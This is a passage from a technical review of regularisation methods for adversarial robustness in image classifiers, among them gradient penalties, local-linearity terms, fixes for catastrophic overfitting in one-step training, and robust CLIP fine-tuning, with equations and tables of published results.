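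*Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compared a penalty on the cross-entropy gradient with one on the gradient of the logit margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The experiments used a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ten-step attack on cross-entropy. At a budget of 3 levels, accuracy under attack was 2.6% with the cross-entropy penalty and 50.1% with the margin penalty. At 9 levels, the figures were 0.4% and 17.0%. An attack on the margin gave similar results. These results fit the linear example, although ten-step attacks without a gradient-free check may overstate the robustness of the network trained with the margin penalty.

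Jacobian penalties take more computation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that penalising the sum of squared entries multiplies the work of double backpropagation by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Etmann's algorithm reduces this work by up to a third for some activation functions. Penalising one random combination of the rows at each step also takes less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations rather than predictions, still describes input-Jacobian penalties as computationally demanding.

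Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, connect these penalties to adversarial training. For small budgets, plain adversarial training approximates a loss-gradient penalty, and TRADES smooths the network more strongly. One can see why by expanding the KL term. Its slope is zero at the clean image, so the leading term is quadratic:

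$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12 \sum_k p_k\,(u_k - \bar u)^2, \qquad u = J\delta, \quad \bar u = \sum_k p_k u_k$$

Here $u$ is the change in the logits. TRADES thus acts on the whole Jacobian, with more weight on the classes to which the network assigns higher probability.

### The early record

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss's input gradient to cross-entropy. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letter images. The penalised networks were more robust than undefended ones to FGSM examples made for other networks. Networks trained on FGSM images at a budget of 0.3 sometimes did slightly better up to that budget, but the penalised networks generally did better beyond it. The penalised networks appeared vulnerable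 to attacks computed directly on them.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed altered images to 11 people. The MNIST images came from an attack that changed each digit until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. The participants agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of the images made for the penalised network and 2.0% of those made for an undefended one. The attack on the penalised network had more often changed the digit in a way that people could see.

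Most of the accuracy tests used one-step attacks. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 trained with the same kind of penalty had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD-20. An undefended network of the same architecture had nearly the same clean accuracy, 95.29%. Strong robustness normally lowers clean accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to have much effect, and the 0% is weak evidence about how a stronger penalty would perform.

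Finlay and Oberman found more robustness on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, one of them gradient-free, and counted only the best attack on each image. They used a ResNeXt-34 with ReLU activations and penalised the squared $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
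| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than the gradient penalty. That matches the lead of the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but at a budget of 8/255, the network trained for that budget leads by 12.7 points. At 2/255, the penalty trails the best network by only 1.7 points and takes half the training time. On ImageNet, they used a squared $\ell_2$ penalty and did not train an adversarial baseline. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 47% of images at 2/255 but only 4% at 8/255.

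### A clean-image penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied the penalty to a Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. Their loss follows the first-order expansion closely:

$$0.8\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)\|_1$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is 4/255, and dividing by $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for how pixel values are rescaled before they enter the network. The ratio of the two weights is 1.5, so the penalty is as strong as the one the expansion would give for a budget of 6/255.

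Training started from a normally trained network and ran for 100 epochs on clean images. The comparison network was trained from the same starting point using a leading adversarial training recipe with three PGD steps at 4/255.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
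| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

For perturbations of up to 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute per batch. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the cross-entropy weight to match, increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

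Small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking, but further checks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make serious masking unlikely. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks, leaving 63.59% accuracy compared with 54% for PGD with 100 steps. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

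The penalty also avoided the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. A Swin-B trained on FGSM images reached 52% accuracy under FGSM at epoch 57 but only 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network did not collapse during its 100 epochs. The two methods are nearly the same to first order, but FGSM training can make the loss surface bend between the clean and attacked images so that the FGSM step becomes ineffective, whereas the penalty measures the slope at the clean image.

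On CIFAR-10 the evidence is weaker. With a small residual network and a perturbation bound of 8/255, the penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. But this adversarially trained baseline is poor, and the ResNet-18 that Waseda and colleagues trained with TRADES scored well above the penalised network on both measures.

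Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling where in the image the gradient is large, rather than how large it is overall. The gradients of robust networks tend to be largest along the edges of objects, so the researchers added a term that rewards a match between the gradient of a likely class's output and a map of image edges. With no penalty on the gradient's size, a Swin-B reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. When they applied the same idea to the gradient of the loss, training did not converge.

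### Why smooth activations matter

Most earlier networks used the ReLU activation, $\max(0,a)$, but Swin transformers use a smooth alternative called GELU. GELU multiplies its input $a$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$, so its slope changes gradually, while the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $a=0$.

To test whether this explains the earlier failures, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in one pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. They fine-tuned each version, including one that kept ReLU, for three epochs to recover its accuracy, then trained it for 50 epochs with both methods.

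| Activation | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Adversarial training: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. With GELU, the penalty trailed adversarial training by 2.6 points.

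The problem appears even with a single hidden unit that contributes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$ to a logit. The slope with respect to $x$ is $vw$ if the unit is active and zero if not. Changing the bias $b$ moves the point at which the unit switches on, but the slope at $x$ stays the same until that point passes $x$, then jumps. The derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use the penalty to adjust $b$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives this for a deep ReLU classifier that reads another network's activations, where a penalty on the gradient of the classifier's output has no effect on any of its biases. Penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy has some effect, because the factor $p - y$ depends on the biases. With GELU, the slope itself changes smoothly with $b$.

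Etmann had also studied the jumps that ReLU causes in the penalised loss and argued that they matter little in practice, because averaging over a batch smooths them out. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network, with 41.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly supports this, but the ResNet-50 result shows that the problem can still be severe with a strong penalty on ImageNet. The optimiser may also have contributed to earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed to train with a strong penalty unless the optimiser was adaptive, such as Adam, and the learning rate was very low at the start, when gradient norms change drastically.

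### Larger budgets

The Swin-B trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap keeps widening at larger budgets but stays below ten points up to 32/255. The adversarially trained network used a training budget of 4/255, so one trained with a smaller budget might have had a larger lead at 1/255 and 2/255.

The first-order expansion would lead one to expect a widening gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss while moving from clean images towards attacked versions of them. At the clean images, the two networks had nearly the same average gradient norm. Closer to the attacked images, the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and its loss became higher than the other network's. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked images, whereas the penalty acts only at the clean ones.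 Terms that penalise curvature or non-linearity are meant to correct this.

A recent method that avoids input gradients has a similar limit. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. They calculate a few input directions to which the network is sensitive from the pattern of active units in a forward pass, and penalise the network's response along those directions. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations lowered the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

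Johnson and Rim measure the budget as a fraction of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. Their networks match those trained with three-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02 and those trained with 40-step PGD up to 0.012, but fall behind at larger budgets. The method's extra computation equals 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, so it saves little over three-step training. They tested it only on MNIST and do not claim that it carries over to larger images.

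### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

Ross and Doshi-Velez combined their penalty with FGSM training on SVHN and found the combination more robust than either method alone against attacks crafted on the network itself. However, they tested it with FGSM, and such a test cannot rule out gradient masking in networks trained on FGSM images.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the $\ell_1$ norm of the output Jacobian on MNIST. On its own, the strongest penalty they tried gave between 6% and 45% accuracy, depending on the architecture, against FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Adding a penalty to FGSM training raised accuracy from 95.72% to 97.60% for one architecture and from 95.52% to 96.62% for another, but lowered it from 98.67% to 97.80% for a third.

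To save time, Seck and colleagues used a different penalty in these combined runs. For each pixel, they added up the derivatives of all the outputs before taking the absolute value. If a pixel raises one class's output by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5, the original penalty is 1 and the faster version is 0, even though this is the kind of change that helps an attacker. The experiment is therefore a poor test of combining a Jacobian penalty with adversarial training.

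Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the combination with the Swin-B on ImageNet, using AutoAttack at 4/255. They trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the gradient penalty computed on adversarial images. They also tried computing the penalty on images with Gaussian noise, starting from the network penalised on clean images.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
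| Penalty on clean images | 77.76 | 51.66 |
| Penalty on noisy images | 77.84 | 52.04 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 56.12 |
| Adversarial training, then penalty on adversarial images | 76.62 | 56.49 |

The combination gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy. Even this small gain may not come from the penalty, since no control received an extra epoch of adversarial training without it. A longer run could give a different result, but so far the penalty looks more useful as a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training than as an addition to it.

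## Penalising curvature and local non-linearity

A penalty on the input gradient controls only how steep the loss is at the clean image. In the earlier example of a loss that bends after two colour levels, halving the initial slope would only reduce the loss's total increase over 8 levels from 1.22 to 1.21. Several methods therefore penalise the bend directly. Some also stabilise one-step adversarial training, which fails when the loss bends between the clean image and the attacked one.

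### Measuring the bend

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the *local linearity measure* as the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its first-order prediction:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label. In the example, $\gamma$ is at least $1.22 - 0.08 = 1.14$.

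The measure gives an upper bound on the loss under attack. Adding and subtracting the first-order prediction gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = \delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big]$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket is never larger than $\gamma$. So for every permitted $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + |\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

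The middle term is at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1$, which a gradient penalty already controls, and $\gamma$ covers what that penalty leaves out. As with Finlay and Oberman's $\omega(\epsilon)$, researchers can only estimate $\gamma$, so a small measured value does not guarantee robustness.

Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ in WRN-28-10 networks that they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Going from four steps to 16 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

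### Curvature along the gradient

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had observed in 2018 that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, and that the curvature is highest along the input gradient. Their method, CURE, penalises curvature in roughly that direction and needs no multi-step attack. If $d$ is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1, and $h$ is a step length, the penalty is

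$$\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hd)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The two gradients are equal if the loss is linear between the two points. The step has to be long enough to reach the bend. In the example, the slope would be the same after a step of one colour level. CURE also penalises bends in only one direction per image.

The published CURE model had 37.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack. Their version of CURE, which used a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule, reached 45.43%.

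### Searching for the largest gap

The *local linearity regulariser* (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches the whole budget for the perturbation $\delta^*$ where the linear prediction is furthest from the loss. Training then minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^*\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises the bend, and the $\mu$ term penalises the slope towards the same point. The search starts from a random point in the budget because the gap and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. It then takes a few gradient steps to widen the gap, projecting back into the budget after each one. The resulting image need not be an adversarial example, since the loss there may be lower than predicted. The networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the theory requires a smooth loss.

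In principle, the slope term is almost redundant. Cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the logits, so a perturbation that changes the loss noticeably to first order normally bends it as well. Qin and colleagues proved that

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+e\big)}$$

where $p_y$ is the clean probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If $e$ is negligible, $p_y = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the slope term is at most 0.17. In practice, removing it lowered accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, so it still matters.

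The CIFAR-10 comparison used a WRN-28-8 with softplus for every method. The multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class separately, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Multi-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 49.48 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 |

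Plain adversarial training leads under PGD-20 but loses eight points under the stronger attack, while LLR loses three. LLR's smaller drop is consistent with its aim of making the loss nearly linear, because a gradient attack works well on such a loss even with few steps.

A larger LLR network, a WRN-40-8, reached 52.81% under the multi-targeted attack. Its AutoAttack accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 52.84%, so the original evaluation was sound. The lead over TRADES is less certain, because the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released is about equally robust under AutoAttack, though LLR's clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher, at 86.28%.

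On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for plain adversarial training. LLR took 7 hours to train and the baseline took 36 on the same hardware, because LLR used two search steps and the baseline used 30. The speed-up would be smaller against the three-step recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as their baseline. The test covered 1,000 images and left out the multi-targeted attack, which would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR had no advantage. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

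Two search steps were also enough on CIFAR-10. Using only the $\gamma$ term, LLR reached 44.50% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack with two steps, but only 1.60% with one. Two-step adversarial training scored 0%, which is not typical of the method. *SORA* reports 42.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for two-step PGD with a step size of 4/255, on a smaller network. Qin and colleagues generally used a step size of 0.1, more than three times the perturbation budget, which may explain their 0% result.

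### How one-step training collapses

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of size 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. As the accuracies diverged, the input gradients at nearby points were no longer aligned.

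FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient's signs stay the same for all perturbations within the budget. If the loss curves too much for this, the FGSM step can overshoot the region where the network makes mistakes, and training on the resulting point does nothing to correct them. This is consistent with a result in *SORA*, where the overfitted network was far more vulnerable to FGSM at small budgets than near its training budget.

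Eric Wong and colleagues, who named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

They also questioned the usual explanation that random starts help by making the perturbations more diverse. Ten-step PGD training was just as robust when they forced every perturbation to a corner of the budget, with 50.64% robust accuracy compared with 50.48% without that constraint. They argued that a random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random start gives an average perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that shorter step and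 no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full-length FGSM, all with early stopping.

Length cannot fully explain the collapse, because N-FGSM, the noise method of de Jorge and colleagues, makes perturbations longer yet usually avoids it. *SORA* attributes N-FGSM's success to variation in perturbation size, which keeps the network from adapting to one size. But the fixed 7/255 step also worked without this variation, so both length and variation probably matter.

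### Keeping gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, *GradAlign*, keeps full-length FGSM steps and penalises disagreement between the input gradients at two points in the budget:

$$R = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

The noise $\eta$ is uniform within the budget. Suppose a two-pixel image has a gradient of (0.03, −0.01) and a noisy copy has (0.06, −0.02). The loss is twice as steep at the copy, but the cosine between the two gradients is 1, so the penalty is zero. GradAlign constrains only the direction of the gradient, which is enough for FGSM because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

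With this term, FGSM training also remained stable at larger budgets and came close to ten-step PGD training, but it needed more compute because of double backpropagation. Pan and Yao measured training times on CIFAR-10 of 5,612 seconds for GradAlign, 1,902 for FGSM with a random start and about 7,000 for multi-step training. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and was less robust under AutoAttack (17.87% against 19.77%).

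The alignment may not be essential. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, replaced the gradients in GradAlign with logits, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment term, and the noise on the images alone still prevented the collapse. Pan and Yao's figures are consistent with this. N-FGSM has no alignment term and takes about a third of GradAlign's training time on CIFAR-10, but its AutoAttack accuracy is nearly the same (47.77% against 47.99%), and on Tiny ImageNet it is 0.9 points higher.

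### Testing linearity with loss values

*Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement* (ELLE), which Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids input gradients in the penalty. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the budget and a third point on the line between them, $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$, with $\alpha$ random between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$R = \big(\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2$$

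If the loss is linear, its value at $x_c$ is the weighted average of its values at the other two points, and the penalty is zero. The formula contains only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. The deviations are usually small, so the weight is large. With a weight of 1,000, a deviation of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the loss.

In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, ELLE took only about half as long as GradAlign, despite needing three extra forward passes, but it was the least stable method. Its AutoAttack accuracy averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Average accuracy under PGD-50 was 47.19%, so PGD missed much of the failure. On Tiny ImageNet, all three runs were close to 18.81%.

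*SORA* found that the weight on ELLE's penalty is hard to set. The ELLE paper recommends 4,000 to 20,000 to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but on wide networks, values in this range often made the penalty overflow and stopped training. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1,000 to 20,000 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.10% to 39.52%.

*SORA* tested how robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10 changes with the attacker's budget, using networks of the same architecture that were all trained for a budget of 8/255.

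| Training | 3/255 (%) | 5/255 (%) | 9/255 (%) | 13/255 (%) | 17/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GradAlign | 71.61 | 61.64 | 42.04 | 23.44 | 10.49 |
| ELLE | 71.35 | 61.90 | 39.69 | 20.09 | 7.96 |
| N-FGSM | 69.08 | 61.35 | 44.31 | 27.94 | 14.21 |
| Ten-step PGD | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |

GradAlign and ELLE do slightly better than ten-step training at 3/255 but much worse at perturbations larger than the training budget. Both methods compare randomly chosen points, which rarely lie along the adversarial directions where the loss tends to curve most.

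### A quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, bound the adversarial loss through the logits instead of the pixels. For fixed logits $z$ and $z'$ on the clean and adversarial images, a second-order expansion of the cross-entropy has a remainder that depends on its second derivatives with respect to the logits. The matrix of these derivatives has a norm of at most 1/2 whatever the network does, and so

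$$\ell(x') \le \ell(x) + (z'-z)\cdot(p-y) + \tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the clean prediction and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. You and Lee train on the right side in place of the usual adversarial cross-entropy. For the cat photograph with logits of 2.2 and 0 before the attack and 1.0 and 1.4 after it, the three terms are 0.11, 0.26 and 0.85. The bound is 1.21, compared with a real adversarial loss of 0.91.

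The last term is the logit-pairing penalty with a fixed weight of 1/4, and the middle term penalises logit changes that raise the loss to first order. Unlike LLR, the bound does not measure the network's non-linearity elsewhere in the perturbation budget, because it uses only the perturbation that the attack found.

You and Lee added the bound to several existing methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

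| Training attack or method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Clean, with bound (%) | AutoAttack, with bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 84.32 | 43.34 | 71.13 | 38.48 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 | 45.17 | 80.76 | 47.00 |
| GradAlign | 82.93 | 45.75 | 79.75 | 47.33 |
| ELLE (variant A) | 82.14 | 43.52 | 77.60 | 45.51 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53 | 48.33 | 80.24 | 49.91 |

The bound adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of robust accuracy in the last four rows. N-FGSM has the best trade-off, losing only half a point of clean accuracy and taking 0.70 hours to train instead of 0.58. Two other one-step methods that start from stored perturbations gain up to 0.9 points under ten-step PGD but almost nothing under AutoAttack. TRADES without the bound is still slightly more robust than every combination, with 50.16% robust accuracy and 82.11% clean accuracy.

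The bound made results worse when combined with FGSM from a random start. You and Lee think it smoothed the loss around poorly chosen perturbations. The network may instead have collapsed early. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD, so an early collapse would have left them with a barely trained network. That would also fit the 13-point drop in clean accuracy.

Gradually replacing the bound with ordinary adversarial cross-entropy during training preserved more clean accuracy. For ten-step PGD, this version had 82.78% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, both higher than the baseline. On 1,000 test images, You and Lee also found that the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels was generally smaller with the bound.

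### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method that *SORA* introduced in 2026, adds no term to the loss. It estimates how far a one-step attack should go before the loss stops rising. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $s$ its signs and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. After a step of size $\alpha$ along $s$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\, s\cdot Hs$$

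If the curvature $s\cdot Hs$ is negative, this parabola peaks at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1/(s\cdot Hs)$. Computing $H$ would take too long, but the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image is approximately $g + \alpha Hs$. Substituting gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{s\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio $r$ is the slope along the attack direction after the step divided by the slope before it. If the slope has halved after 5 colour levels, $r$ is 0.5 and the loss peaks at 10 levels. If the slope has not fallen, the formula gives no limit on the step size, so SORA uses its maximum step.

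The weight update already backpropagates through the attacked image, so continuing the backward pass to the pixels gives $g'$ with almost no extra computation. SORA averages $r$ over earlier batches and uses the average for the next batch. It replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of about 5 colour levels and caps the step at twice the budget. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and $\alpha^*$.

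*SORA* also uses the cosine between $g$ and $g'$, which it calls *PertAlign*, as a warning sign. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. GradAlign's cosine began to fall at the same batch, so PertAlign's practical advantage is that it needs no extra passes.

Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of small medical images of tissue.

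| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 82.61 / 42.48 | 52.70 / 0.00 | 60.34 / 1.03 |
| GradAlign | 82.40 / 42.49 | 57.50 / 20.67 | 45.71 / 0.77 |
| ELLE | 83.74 / 40.63 | 57.94 / 19.70 | 79.80 / 34.60 |
| N-FGSM | 79.05 / 43.95 | 53.43 / 21.75 | 74.86 / 1.90 |
| SORA | 79.90 / 43.83 | 54.74 / 21.56 | 84.88 / 35.54 |
| Two-step PGD | 83.78 / 42.30 | 58.65 / 20.72 | 83.49 / 40.84 |
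| Ten-step PGD | 79.37 / 46.15 | 53.57 / 22.88 | 77.62 / 50.70 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SORA and N-FGSM differ in robustness by no more than the variation between runs. SORA used the maximum step for nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training, so the curvature estimate had little effect. On PathMNIST, it adjusted the step constantly, and removing the adjustment lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

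The other methods were run with their creators' recommended settings, which partly explains why they failed on PathMNIST. With half its usual step size, N-FGSM reached 37.08% on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, but this lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. ELLE reached 44.21% with a weight of 16,000, close to SORA, but it takes twice as long to train and uses three times the memory. GradAlign reached at most 8.65% with any of the five weights tried.

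Other methods are sometimes more robust than SORA. With a WRN-28 on Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM had 16.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 14.31%, though SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. At a training budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had 29.23% accuracy under ten-step PGD and SORA had 27.12%, though SORA's clean accuracy was again higher. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD was 5.3 points more robust than SORA, but it needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, while SORA needs two of each.

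## Feature and KL terms for CLIP and language models

Most of the networks described so far learn a single classification task, so an added term has to balance accuracy against robustness on that task only. A pretrained model has abilities that its users want to keep, many on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, so feature and KL terms often compare the current model with a frozen copy of the original. Some of these terms make the model robust, while others only preserve its existing abilities and leave robustness to another part of the loss.

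### Fine-tuning CLIP with captions

CLIP is an image–text model trained on about 400 million captioned images. Its image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ map images and captions to vectors, called *embeddings*, in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no training on those classes. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so they inherit the encoder's weaknesses.

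Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed an adversarial fine-tuning loss that later papers call TeCoA. It trains the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen:

$$\max_{x'}\; -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $t_k$ is the caption for class $k$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is plain adversarial training with the caption embeddings as the final layer. It raised average robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets by more than 31 points.

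*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA's only text is the captions of the ImageNet classes, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. Its loss also depends only on cosine similarities, so the lengths of embeddings can change arbitrarily. LLaVA uses unnormalised vectors, so such changes can disrupt its language model.

### FARE

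Their alternative, FARE, drops the captions and the cross-entropy. With $\phi_0$ as the frozen original encoder, the loss is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE needs no labels because its target is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The loss penalises the distance between this target and the new encoder's embedding of any image within the perturbation budget. Since the budget includes the clean image itself, the same distance term makes the encoder robust and preserves its existing abilities.

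Schlarmann and colleagues proved that moving an embedding by a distance $r$ changes its cosine similarity with any caption by at most $2r$ divided by the embedding's original length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity with any caption changes by at most 0.1. A change this small can still alter the prediction when two captions have similar scores.

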